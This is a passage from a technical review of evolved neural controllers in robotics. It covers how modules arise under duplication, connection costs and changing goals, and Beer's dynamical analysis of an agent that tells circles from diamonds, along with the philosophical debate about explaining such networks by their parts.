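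Nolfi gives two reasons why modules should follow the proximal description. First, different distal behaviours often require the same response. The robot can tell a wall from a cylinder in only a few positions, and everywhere else it has no reason to move differently with a full gripper than with an empty one. A network with separate modules for the two gripper states has to evolve those shared responses twice. Second, modules for "approach a cylinder" and "avoid a wall" might be simple, but a selector would have to classify every object correctly before choosing between them. Evolution shaped Nolfi's modules and selectors together, so it could keep both simple.

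In the other robots, too, competing modules mostly served to produce sharply different movements in response to similar sensor readings. On average, the evolved robots used about six of the eight modules, in about five of the 16 possible combinations.

### Copies that come to specialise

Nolfi based his conclusion on inspecting individual robots. Four years later, in *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (2000) measured the match between modules and behaviours statistically and found that it depends on where the modules come from. They used the same robot task and compared two ways of supplying the modules. In one, every output had two competing modules with different random weights from the start, as in Nolfi's experiment. In the other, every output began with one module, and a rare mutation could add an exact copy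 of it. Later mutations could make the copies differ.

The researchers divided the robot's behaviour into two sub-behaviours: finding and picking up a cylinder, and finding a wall and releasing the cylinder there. They recorded each robot for 500 time steps and used a chi-square test to check whether the modules in control were related to the current sub-behaviour, where a larger value means a closer relation.

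| | Modules present from the start | Modules added by duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with a significant relation | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median chi-square value | 19 | 232 |
| Lowest and highest value | 2 and 439 | 32 and 496 |

Successive time steps are similar, so the test overstates the significance of each result, but this applies to both groups and hardly affects the comparison. Two of the robots with modules from the start had values above 400. Nolfi's finding of no correspondence therefore holds for some robots with his architecture but not all.

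To see how duplicated modules specialise, Calabretta and colleagues traced the ancestors of one successful robot back through all 1,000 generations. The module for the left wheel was the last to duplicate, in generation 329. At first the copies were identical, so it made no difference which one was in control. In generation 330, two mutations changed the selector of one copy, and the modules began to alternate, mostly according to whether the robot was carrying something. The robot's behaviour still didn't change, because both modules sent the same value to the wheel. In generation 331, a mutation raised one weight in the second module's output neuron from 4.04 to 4.67, and the robot's fitness rose. Changing the weight back lowered fitness, and so did giving the new weight to both modules. The new value was useful only in the situations the second module controlled.

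Two more mutations in generation 332 completed the switch. The published weights show how it works, if they follow the order of the sensors. Subtracting the first selector's input from the second's gives approximately

$$d = 0.2\,s_3 - 5.3\,s_4 + 10.1\,g - 0.3$$

Here *s*<sub>3</sub> and *s*<sub>4</sub> are the readings of two front sensors, between 0 and 1, and *g* is 1 if the gripper holds an object and 0 if it doesn't. With an empty gripper, *d* is at most −0.1, so the first module always has control. With a full gripper, *d* is at least 4.5, so the second module does.

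Duplication leads to specialisation more reliably because the two modules start out identical. When modules have unrelated weights, a mutation that switches control from one to the other immediately changes the robot's movements, usually for the worse. The same mutation is harmless when the modules are identical, so it can persist until another mutation adapts one copy to the situations in which it now acts. After that, reversing the division would reduce fitness.

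These results are also easier to reconcile with Nolfi's reasoning than they first appear. The two sub-behaviours that Calabretta and colleagues tested correspond to an empty and a full gripper, and a single sensor can distinguish the two. The observer's division of the behaviour happens to match one the robot can sense directly, so the selector needs no complicated classification. The experiment gives no evidence that copies would specialise in, for example, walls and cylinders, which are much harder for the robot to tell apart.

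Specialisation did not make the robots better at the task. Robots with duplicated modules reached about the same final score as robots with modules from the start, and took slightly longer to reach it. Calabretta and colleagues point out that both groups were close to the best possible score, so a harder task might reveal an advantage. In this experiment, though, specialisation resulted from how the modules arose, not from selection for it.

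### A score for modules in the wiring

The experimenters supplied the modules in both of these studies, even though evolution decided how to use them. Finding out whether modules can appear in unstructured wiring requires a measure of how well a network divides into densely connected groups. The most common one is the modularity score *Q*:

$$Q = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

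*L* is the number of connections in the network, and *l<sub>s</sub>* is the number inside group *s*. *d<sub>s</sub>* is the sum of the connections of every neuron in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice. The first term is the fraction of connections that lie inside the group, and the second is the fraction expected if the same neurons were connected at random. A program tries different ways of dividing the network and keeps the division with the highest *Q*.

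Suppose six neurons form two triangles, with one connection between the triangles. There are seven connections, three of them inside each triangle, and *d<sub>s</sub>* is 7 for each triangle. *Q* is therefore 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. If all six neurons connect to one another, there are 15 connections, and dividing the network into the same two groups gives a *Q* of 2 × (3/15 − (15/30)²) = −0.1. This is lower than the *Q* of 0 for treating the network as a single group.

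*Q* measures only wiring, and the two-wheeled agents from the first section show that wiring can be a poor guide to function. With all connections counted equally, *Q* is about 0.17 for the four neurons with paired wiring, although both pairs serve both tasks. It is 0 for the four neurons with all-to-all wiring, although two of them serve only the approach to the lamp and the other two only the retreat from the wall. A positive *Q* can also arise by chance, because the program searches for the best way to divide the network, and a sparse random network can usually be divided in a way that looks fairly modular.

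### Goals that change but share parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported in 2005 that modules can evolve when the goal keeps changing, as long as the successive goals are made of the same smaller problems. One of their tasks used a simple artificial retina with eight pixels, four on each side, where certain patterns on each side count as objects. The network has to answer either whether both sides contain an object or whether at least one side does. Both goals require it to recognise left and right objects, and they differ only in how the two answers combine. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) summarises this work as showing that networks became modular and adapted quickly when such goals alternated, but did neither under a constant goal.

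A single neuron with two weights can show how alternating between goals favours modular networks. Its output is *ax*<sub>1</sub> + *bx*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose the first goal is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Any weights with *a* + *b* = 2 achieve this, such as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. The second goal is to output 2 when the inputs are 1 and −1, which requires *a* − *b* = 2. Only *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 achieve both goals, and these weights remove the connection to the second input. A population under one goal can drift anywhere along a line of equally good solutions, most of which use both inputs. When the goals alternate, selection favours networks near the point where the two lines cross, because they need the least change at each switch. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) used an exactly solvable model to explain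 why modules emerge so quickly under such goals, and why evolution itself speeds up.

Changing goals don't always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated networks of genes whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to one another. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes were involved in the contest. It is also uncertain how many natural environments change in the required way and often enough, so Clune and colleagues looked for a cause of modularity that works under a constant goal.

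### A cost for connections

Biological connections take energy and material to build and maintain, and long ones delay signals. Clune and colleagues tested whether selection for fewer and shorter connections is enough to produce modules. They evolved networks on the retina task with the fixed goal of detecting objects on both sides. The networks had up to three hidden layers, and mutations could add connections, remove them or change their strength. In one treatment, selection depended only on the share of the 256 patterns that a network answered correctly. In the other, selection also favoured a low total of squared connection lengths, but this total counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks, so performance remained more important. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000.

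| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate neurons that answer the left and right problems perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to switch from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to switch from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

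The last two rows are medians from a further experiment, which started from networks that already performed perfectly. Penalising connections thus produced modules, improved performance and made the networks quicker to adapt. Clune and colleagues suggest that performance improved because the penalty left fewer connections and neurons for evolution to tune.

Several controls suggest that the connection cost caused the modularity. Counting connections instead of measuring their lengths had a similar effect. Replacing the cost with a random number did not, so the result doesn't come just from having a second objective. Modules also failed to evolve when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, so that the left and right pixels were no longer on separate sides, *Q* was still 0.35.

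A connection cost tends to make networks look modular even when there are no separate functions for the modules to serve. Clune and colleagues gave networks a problem with no separable parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Networks with a connection cost still had a significantly higher *Q* than networks without one, though lower than on the original problem. Even on the original problem, which had two clear halves, the inputs from the two sides shared a module in 44% of runs.

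Whether modules evolve also depends on the form of mutation. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that mutations that multiply connection strengths by random numbers produce modules when the goal is modular, whereas mutations that add random numbers produce them only in special situations. Multiplication keeps a weak connection weak. For example, multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, but adding 0.5 gives 0.51. Many evolved controllers, including Ruppin's foraging agents, had additive mutations and no penalty for connections, so little pushed their wiring towards modules.

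### An arm and a hand

The retina networks classified patterns and had no body. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), a review, notes that Clune and colleagues studied the controller of a "conceptual creature in simulation" rather than a physical robot. In an agent with a body, the network's output changes its later input, and the parts of the body may suggest how to divide the network.

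In *Spontaneous Evolution of Structural Modularity in Robot Neural Network Controllers*, Bongard (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated arm with three segments and a hand with two jointed fingers. The hand had to grasp an object that could be on the left or the right and large or small, so there were four environments. The network had 14 on/off neurons, six for the arm and eight for the hand, and each pair of neurons set the angle of one joint. The neurons received the object's side and size at the first time step, and the network then ran without input. Bongard scored the final pose by how close both fingertips came to the object's edge.

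Each run began with one environment, and Bongard added the other three as the population mastered them. He also required the robot to succeed when the first reading of any one neuron was wrong, which gave 15 starting states for each environment and 60 cases in all. He carried out 500 runs in each of six versions of the experiment. To measure modularity, he added the connection density within the arm to that within the hand, and divided the sum by the corresponding sum for connections from arm to hand and from hand to arm:

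$$m = \frac{c_{\text{arm,arm}} + c_{\text{hand,hand}}}{c_{\text{arm,hand}} + c_{\text{hand,arm}}}$$

An *m* of 1 means that connections are equally dense everywhere. It rose highest, to nearly 2.5, when the network had to settle into a fixed state and the four environments came before the faulty readings. At that value, if the arm and the hand had the same density, about 72% of all connections were within the arm or within the hand, compared with 51% for connections spread evenly. Modularity rose less when the robot could also end in a repeating cycle of poses, or didn't have to settle at all.

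Bongard attributes the result to the task. When a large object moves from left to right, the arm has to swing to the other side while the hand keeps its shape. When a small object replaces a large one in the same place, the hand has to change and the arm doesn't. A connection from an arm neuron to a hand neuron makes it harder to change one without the other. Connections within each part remain useful because they help correct wrong readings.

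This is the clearest case of evolved modules in a controller's wiring matching parts of the behaviour that an observer would name, here reaching to one side and shaping the hand. As in the duplication experiment, the observer's categories are also ones the robot senses directly, since every joint receives one signal for side and one for size. Bongard chose the division into arm and hand before measuring, so the result can't come from searching for the most favourable grouping, as a high *Q* can. But he measured only connections, and did not silence neurons to see whether reaching and grasping could fail separately. His mutations also kept each neuron at two or three incoming connections, which works somewhat like a connection cost, and he left open how much this contributed.

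Later robot studies suggest that sparse wiring and the body both affect how easily modules evolve. *Modularity and Sparsity*, which reports an experiment with physical robots, cites a 2015 simulation in which modules evolved faster from sparse starting networks than from dense ones when selection penalised connections. In *Evolving Robot Morphology Facilitates the Evolution of Neural Modularity and Evolvability*, Bongard, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2015) let the robot's body evolve together with its network and concluded that this makes modular networks easier to evolve.

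### When modules bring no advantage

The main contrary evidence also comes from a task with a small retina. A network receives one of nine patterns in one of nine positions on a 25-pixel grid and has to identify both the pattern and its position. Each hidden neuron can connect to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. A 1989 study found that networks with separate hidden neurons for the two answers had an advantage. John Bullinaria later evolved the architecture and learning settings of networks that then learned the task by gradient descent, and found that the advantage depended on how they learned.

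Bowers and Bullinaria (2005), in *Embryological Modelling of the Evolution of Neural Architecture*, summarise those results. Networks tended to become modular when they learned by reducing the sum of squared errors. They always became non-modular when they used a more efficient measure of error called cross-entropy, or when evolution could choose the learning method. The two measures correct mistakes at different rates. If an output neuron gives *y* where the right answer is *t*, the corrections to its input are proportional to

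$$(t-y)\,y(1-y)\ \text{ for squared error,}\qquad (t-y)\ \text{ for cross-entropy.}$$

When the right answer is 1 and the neuron gives 0.01, learning from squared errors produces a correction of about 0.0098, while the other method produces one of 0.99. A network that learns from squared errors is therefore very slow to correct its most confident mistakes. Separate modules helped this slower learner, so they may have been compensating for a weakness in its learning method.

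Bowers and Bullinaria then grew networks from a single simulated cell that divided, moved and extended connections under the control of evolving genes. Non-modular networks evolved with both measures of error as long as connections could reach far enough. Limiting the connections' reach reduced the number of hidden neurons that served both answers, but evolution took longer to find good networks, and it found none with squared errors and the shortest reach. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria describes non-modular architectures as the most efficient in many simulations.

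Restricting the wiring thus impaired performance here, while penalising connections improved it in the work of Clune and colleagues. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. In the eight-pixel task, the left object depends only on the left pixels, so a modular network can drop half of its input connections without losing information. In the what-and-where task, both answers depend on the whole grid, so two modules would each need all 25 pixels. Bullinaria's networks also learned during their lives, whereas the eight-pixel networks relied on evolution alone.

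Network size also makes a difference. *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size* (Tosh and McNally, 2015) compared networks whose wiring stayed fixed while their weights evolved. Small networks had 16 inputs and eight hidden neurons, and large ones had 96 and 48. In the modular version, each group of eight inputs connected only to its own four hidden neurons. The networks had to respond to 100 of 256 random patterns and ignore the rest. Tosh and McNally repeated the comparison in three variants, with 20 runs of each. The table compares the modular networks with fully connected ones.

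| Version of the experiment | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Modular worse | Modular learns faster, then equal |
| Task is to pick out faint patterns | Equal | Modular better |
| Stronger output needed for a "yes" | Modular worse | Equal |
| Neurons less sensitive to their input | Modular worse | Modular worse by a wider margin |

In three of the four versions, modular networks improved relative to fully connected ones as network size increased. The number of connections, rather than their arrangement, may be part of the reason. Between the inputs and the hidden layer, the small modular network has 64 connections and the small fully connected one has 128. The large modular network has 384 and the large fully connected one has 4,608, twelve times as many weights to tune.

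Tosh and McNally therefore included a third kind of network, with as many connections as the modular one but placed at random. The modular networks did slightly better than these when both were large. A separate series that tested more sizes showed a much larger advantage at small to intermediate sizes, but it had only five runs per size. Modules may therefore be a good way to arrange connections when an organism can have only a few. The wiring could not evolve in these experiments, so they show which networks perform well, not which ones would evolve.

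### From modules in the wiring to modules of function

*Q* counts every connection, including those that have no effect on behaviour, so it can conceal a separation between circuits. In the all-to-all agent from the first section, the lamp sensor drives neurons A and B, the bumper drives C and D, and the six connections among the four neurons are idle. Counting the two sensors as nodes, the network has ten connections. Its best division puts each sensor with the two neurons it drives, and *Q* is 2 × (3/10 − (10/20)²) = 0.1. Without the idle connections, four remain, and *Q* for the same division rises to 2 × (2/4 − (4/8)²) = 0.5.

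It therefore helps to find the part of the network that produces the behaviour before looking for modules. In *Identifying Core Functional Networks and Functional Modules within Artificial Neural Networks*, Velez and Clune (2016) call this part the core functional network. They find it and its functional modules with subsets regression, a statistical technique that tests how well many different sets of variables predict an outcome and keeps a small set that predicts it well. This resembles Bohm and colleagues' search for the smallest group of neurons that carries the information about an output. Unlike *Q*, a functional method can place two neurons in the same module even if no connection joins them.

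If the variables are recorded activities, the regression, like the information measures, can wrongly identify a copied signal as the source, and a researcher needs lesions to tell them apart. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a study of trained networks, lists separate modifiability among the criteria for a functional module, meaning that impairing one module should leave the others working. Structure alone is a poor guide to functional modules in trained networks too. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* reports that moderate structural modularity is not enough for modules to specialise.

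Bongard's controllers would suit such a test because reaching and grasping can be measured separately. A researcher could silence each arm neuron in turn and record whether the arm still swings to the correct side and whether the fingers still take the right shape for the object. Bongard's score, the distance between the fingertips and the object, can't separate the two, because a correctly shaped hand still misses if the arm carries it to the wrong place.

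## Is the behaviour produced in the network at all?

Researchers who lesion neurons, record them or sort them into modules look for the source of behaviour inside the network. But an agent's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves, so part of what produces a behaviour may lie outside the network. Bohm and colleagues raised the possibility that their block-catching agents used their surroundings, instead of their neurons, to store information about a block. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, argues more generally that behaviour belongs to the network, body and environment as one coupled system, and that none of the three produces it alone.

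### Two linked systems

Let *s* stand for the states of all the neurons and *x* for the position of an object relative to the agent. The coupled system then has two equations:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = F\big(s, I(x)\big), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = G\big(x, M(s)\big)$$

*F* is the rule by which the neurons change, such as the CTRNN equation in the first section, and *G* describes how the agent and the object move. The body links the two. Its sensors turn the object's position into an input *I*, and its motors turn neural activity into a movement *M*. Each equation contains the state of the other system, so neither can be solved on its own.

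A single neuron is enough to show what this can lead to. Suppose the neuron's state is the speed at which the object's position changes, and the neuron responds to that position with a delay:

$$\tau\frac{ds}{dt} = -s - kx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = s$$

If a researcher holds the object still relative to the agent, *s* moves smoothly to −*kx* and stays there. If the researcher holds the neuron's state constant instead, the object drifts past at a constant speed. Neither part swings back and forth. When the two are connected, putting the second equation into the first gives

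$$\tau\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + \frac{dx}{dt} + kx = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. If 4*k*τ is greater than 1, the agent overshoots the object, turns back and overshoots again, in ever smaller swings. With *k* = 1, the agent swings if the neuron's time constant τ is 1, but not if it is 0.2. Silencing the neuron would stop the swings, so a researcher with only that result might conclude that the neuron generates the rhythm by itself.

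### An agent that tells circles from diamonds

Beer's agent also swings back and forth. It has a round body 30 units wide and moves left and right while objects fall towards it at a constant speed. It has to catch circles 30 units wide and avoid diamonds with sides of 30 units, which measure 42.4 units from corner to corner. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger signal the closer the object is. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Clark says such behaviours seem, at least on the surface, suited to more traditional ways of breaking a problem down.

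The network is a CTRNN with 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, send signals to five interneurons, which all connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The left and right halves mirror each other. Seven of 14 evolutionary runs produced an agent that scored above 90%. The best agent, which Beer analysed, scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

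This agent moves until the object is in the centre of its view, then scans it by moving from side to side. At first it moves in much the same way under a circle as under a diamond. At the second reversal it turns back towards a circle, but under a diamond it pauses and then moves further away. The scans under a circle get smaller until the agent stops beneath it.

Beer tested objects of many shapes and widths and found that the agent relies mainly on width. It catches objects narrower than about 33 units and avoids most wider ones. A corner pointing down at the agent makes little difference.

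When Beer held the objects at a fixed height instead of letting them fall, the agent's responses depended on the height. At a height of 75, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At a height of 50, it did the reverse. The agent never meets this situation in normal trials, because it has already caught or avoided the object by then. The network therefore has no fixed rule linking circles to approach. Its responses amount to telling the shapes apart only when the object falls at the usual speed and the agent has moved in the usual way.

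### When does the agent commit itself?

To find out when the agent chooses, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments of the fall. If the agent still behaved as if the first object were there, it had already chosen.

The agent's commitment changed sharply several times during a single fall. With a circle, the agent was uncommitted while it centred the object and largely committed to catching during the first scan. During later scans it was uncommitted again, except at each reversal. It became largely committed for good only at the last reversal, when the catch was almost complete. With a diamond, it was fairly committed to avoiding by the time it paused, but wavered later. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to speak of a decision that comes before the movement expressing it.

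The experiment shows that the choice stays reversible until late in the fall, but something in the network could still stand for the choice. A network with a clear internal signal for "circle" would also change course after an exchange if it kept updating that signal with the new evidence the exchange provides.

### Which parts of the explanation refer to neurons?

Beer explains the behaviour by separating the effect of the object's position on the agent's movement from the effect of that movement on the object's position. For every position in the agent's view, he calculates the horizontal speed the agent would eventually reach if the object stayed there. The resulting map has regions where the agent would centre the object, regions where the agent would avoid it, and a central region where the agent would stop.

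In a real trial the object moves, and the neurons lag behind their changing input. The agent therefore overshoots the object and enters a region on the other side that turns it back, which produces the scans. When Beer made the interneurons react faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

Circles end up in the central region with the agent moving slowly enough to stop. For diamonds, the avoidance regions are larger and reach higher, so they push the object out of the way before it can settle in the centre. The reason is partly geometrical. A wide object touches the outer rays when it is still far away. For a diamond of width *w*, the central region begins at a height of

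$$y = \frac{m\,w}{2}$$

where *m* is the slope of the sixth ray. The region therefore begins 41% higher for a diamond 42.4 units wide than for one 30 units wide. Nothing in the formula describes a neuron, but the network determines why the sixth ray matters. When the middle five rays or all seven detect an object, inhibition of the interneurons outweighs excitation, and the agent stops.

The timing of the scans also explains why the agent mistakenly catches some diamonds about 40 units wide, although it avoids narrower and wider ones. The paths of objects that start on the left and on the right cross several times at the midline. Circles come to rest where the paths would cross for the fourth time. Wider objects reach the central region earlier, and at certain widths the agent catches them at the third crossing instead. Beer predicted two further ranges of width at which the agent would catch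 diamonds, at the second crossing and at the first. Tests confirmed both ranges, one from about 48 to 54 units and the other starting at about 59.

At the level of neurons, Beer asked what ends the final scan under a circle. Interneuron 9 drives the scans in one direction. On the last scan, interneuron 12 also becomes active, silences interneuron 9 and opposes its effect on the motors. When Beer cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the central region, the agent overshot the circle and avoided it, as he had predicted.

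| What needs explaining | Main elements of the explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent scans from side to side | Delay in the neurons, and the movement that changes their input |
| Width separates the two shapes | Angle of the rays, shape of the object, inhibition when the middle rays are active |
| The agent catches diamonds of certain widths | Timing of the scans relative to the fall |
| The last scan under a circle ends early | Interneuron 12 silencing interneuron 9 |

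The neural account is incomplete because Beer left interneuron 10 out of his analysis. He did so because removing it barely reduced the avoidance of diamonds, from 99.38% to 99.18%. But removing it also reduced performance with circles from 95.08% to 88.77%, more than doubling the shortfall from a perfect score. Beer attributes this drop to a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour, which he does not explain further.

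### Rhythms that pass through the body

In walking agents, the rhythm can come from the feedback loop through the body. Gallagher and Beer (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, evolved a one-legged agent that walked to where an object would land. By removing neurons from the best network, they found that two motor neurons and the leg's angle sensors generate most of the leg's rhythm. The pair of neurons has two resting states, and the leg's changing angle switches the pair between them.

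The same circuit also produces different timing in different conditions. When the foot is up, the leg swings for the same length of time in both directions, but when the agent walks, the leg has to push the whole body during one half of the cycle, and the two halves differ in length. This difference comes from the masses of the leg and the body, so recordings of the neurons alone would not explain it.

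Bongard (2002), in *Evolved Sensor Fusion and Dissociation in an Embodied Agent*, lesioned both the sensors and the neurons of a four-legged robot in a physics simulation. The robot had to walk to the source of a chemical in any of four places. It had touch sensors in its feet, angle sensors in its shoulders and hips, and a chemical sensor at the tip of each of two antennae. Six hidden neurons, all connected to one another, lay between the sensors and eight motors. All ten evolutionary runs succeeded within 50 generations. Bongard took the best network from each of three stages of one run and replaced the signals of each kind of sensor with zeros.

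| Sensors silenced | Generation 15 | Generation 25 | Generation 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | Walking fails | Walking fails | Walking fails |
| Angle | No clear effect | Walking partly impaired | Walking partly impaired |
| Chemical | Steering changes | Steering changes | Walks on, but not to the source |

Bongard included connections among the hidden neurons so that the network could produce a rhythm without sensor input. But walking depended on touch, both in this network and in the best networks of two other runs, so the evolved rhythm apparently requires the feet to meet the ground. The lesion leaves some doubt about this, because it held the touch sensors at zero, and they normally give only their highest or lowest value. It therefore removed the timing of the steps and also gave the network a signal it had never received during evolution.

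Steering, by contrast, had become partly localised. In the final network, silencing hidden neuron 1 or hidden neuron 4 had nearly the same effect as silencing both chemical sensors. At generation 25 only neuron 4 showed this effect, and weakly, and at generation 15 no neuron did. Bongard presumes that the other four neurons control walking. He judged the similarity from the robot's path in four trials and silenced the neurons one at a time, so the evidence is only suggestive. It does show that the coupled-system view and localisation are compatible, since a behaviour can need the ground, the legs and the touch sensors while particular neurons adjust its direction.

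How much the network has to do alone depends on the task. Gallagher and Beer also evolved agents that went blind as soon as they began to move towards a falling object. In two of three runs, the agents still stopped in roughly the right place over much of the range. They also had no sensors for their own movement, so once they set off, only the states of their neurons could determine where they stopped. Gallagher and Beer left open whether one neuron or a group stored the position.

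### Wheeler's argument against explanation by parts

In *Friends Reunited?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Wheeler separates two challenges that evolved robots pose to explanations based on inner representations. The first, which he calls "nontrivial causal spread", occurs when factors outside the nervous system account for flexible behaviour that researchers would normally credit to representations. He thinks defenders of representations can answer it.

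He considers the other, continuous reciprocal causation, more serious. It occurs when the contributions of the parts depend heavily on context and keep changing over time. In a book from the same year, Wheeler uses this idea against explanation by parts in general. The argument has three steps:

1. To explain a behaviour by parts, a researcher must be able to identify the parts reliably and give each a distinct and stable role.
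2. In some evolved networks every part continuously influences the others and responds to them, so what each part contributes keeps changing.
3. No part of such a network has a stable role, and explanation by parts therefore fails there.

Wheeler concludes that the more reciprocal causation there is, the harder the explanation becomes. Some researchers who evolve controllers report such difficulties. McHale and Husbands (2004), in *GasNets and other Evolvable Neural Networks applied to Bipedal Locomotion*, write that researchers can rarely break evolved circuits down into functions except in the most trivial cases. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves.

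Feedback alone is not enough for the second step. The two motor neurons in Pasemann and colleagues' robots influence each other continuously, yet the researchers explained how they work and rebuilt the controller by hand. The command neuron in Ruppin's agents receives signals from the whole network and still has one recognisable role. Reciprocal connections complicate such explanations only if they make a neuron's effect on the behaviour change often and in ways no simple rule describes.

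The first step is also open to question. Interneuron 9 in Beer's agent always excites one motor neuron and inhibits the other, which moves the agent towards an object on one side and away from an object on the other. An explanation can combine fixed local roles like this one with a changing situation.

### The mechanist reply

Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, uses Beer's agent to answer Wheeler. For Zednik, a mechanism consists of parts, their operations and their organisation. He identifies two parts in Beer's analysis, the network in its body (described by the 14 neural equations) and the environment (described by the other two). The map of speeds gives the operation of the network in its body, and the paths of the objects across the map give the operation of the environment. Laying the paths over the map shows how the two parts together produce scanning. On this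 account the mechanism exists, but it extends beyond the network.

Zednik also points out that Beer analysed the network in parts, calculating a separate map of speeds for each of four interneurons. The sum of these maps closely matched the map for the whole network. Zednik says a good description of a mechanism should let researchers manipulate it, and Beer's does. For example, enlarging the central region makes the agent catch more objects.

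This reply shows that continuous feedback between an agent and its environment doesn't rule out a description in terms of parts. It is less effective against Wheeler's claim about networks, because anyone who simulates an agent writes separate equations for the network and the world. Every simulated agent can therefore be divided this way, however complex the interactions among its neurons.

The sum of the four maps shows that the interneurons' effects on the motors roughly add up, but not that the interneurons work independently, because Beer calculated each one's activity with the signals from the others included. Comparing their responses with and without those signals is a better test of independence. Beer found that the signals strengthened some responses and weakened others. They also created regions of hysteresis, like those in Pasemann's robots, where the object's position alone doesn't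 determine what an interneuron contributes.

Other philosophers reject the assumption behind the dispute that an explanation has to describe a mechanism. In *The Nonmechanistic Option*, Meyer (2018) argues that a dynamical model can explain a behaviour without any account of underlying parts, if it correctly describes what would happen under interventions. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, hold that Beer's models can explain in this way. Beer's prediction that the agent would catch diamonds at extra widths fits their view, because he derived it from the crossing paths before he explained what the neurons do.

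Zednik later widened the idea of a mechanism in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, which argues that a few standard examples have given philosophers too narrow a view of how scientists find and describe mechanisms. Under a wider definition, more analyses count as mechanistic, so the label reveals less about where in the network a function is located.

### How to decide in a given agent

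Two experiments would separate these possibilities. In the first, the researcher records what the sensors receive during a normal run, then replays those signals to the network while its movements have no effect on them. If the network still produces the normal motor commands, it needs the signals but doesn't need to influence them at that moment. In Bongard's robot, replaying normal touch signals would also avoid the unnatural zeros. In the second experiment, the researcher holds the input constant. If a rhythm continues, the network can generate it alone.

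The other experiment measures how stable a neuron's role is. The researcher silences the neuron briefly in many different states of the network and compares the effects on movement. Suppose neuron A affects an agent's speed, and neuron B is off half the time:

| Change in speed when A is silenced | B off | B on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable role | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Role that depends on B | −2 | +2 | 0 |

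In the second case, A's average contribution is zero even though A matters in both conditions. A researcher can still explain the network in terms of its parts by saying that B reverses A's effect. But in a network of 14 neurons that are each on or off, any one neuron can be silenced under 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 combinations of the others. The mechanists are right about that agent if a short list of rules predicts the effects in conditions the researcher has not yet tried, and Wheeler is right if every new condition needs a new rule.

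Beer made a successful prediction of this kind about the effect of cutting the connection between interneurons 12 and 9, but it covered only one moment in one agent. Ruppin's group tested predictions for many combinations of lesions, but those lesions lasted for the agent's whole life, so the tests could not show whether a neuron's role changed from moment to moment.

### Dynamics and information in the same agent

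Beer thinks the information measures described in the fifth section still have a place in the coupled-system view. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, he describes information theory and dynamical systems theory as "distinct mathematical lenses" for examining the same system. He and Paul Williams applied both to one set of evolved agents in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015).

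Each agent first watched an object fall without being able to act. A second object then fell, and the agent had to catch or avoid it depending on whether it was larger or smaller than the first. The agent therefore had to retain information about the first object's size until the second fell.

For the information analysis, Beer and Williams measured how much information each neuron's state carried about the size of the first object at every moment. This showed where the agent kept the information until the second object appeared. For the dynamical analysis, they treated the sensory input as fixed at each moment and worked out which states the network could settle into, much as Beer had done for his map of speeds. Early in the second object's fall, the network had only one such state. Later it had two, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance.

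The two analyses are related because information depends on how far the paths of different trials stay apart. Suppose the first object has four equally common sizes, and an agent without noise starts every trial in the same state. If each size leaves a neuron at a different value, the neuron carries 2 bits about size. If the paths for the two smaller sizes merge and those for the two larger sizes merge, it carries 1 bit. If all four merge, it carries no information about size. In line with this, Beer and Williams found a neuron that carried the most information about the relative size of the two objects when the paths for catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

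Neither analysis can replace the other. A single trial has a path but no mutual information, which is calculated across many trials. The information analysis identifies which neurons' states vary with the object's size, but not how that variation leads to a movement. The dynamical analysis shows how a small difference between two states grows until the agent moves in opposite directions, without directly measuring what any neuron's state reveals about the object.

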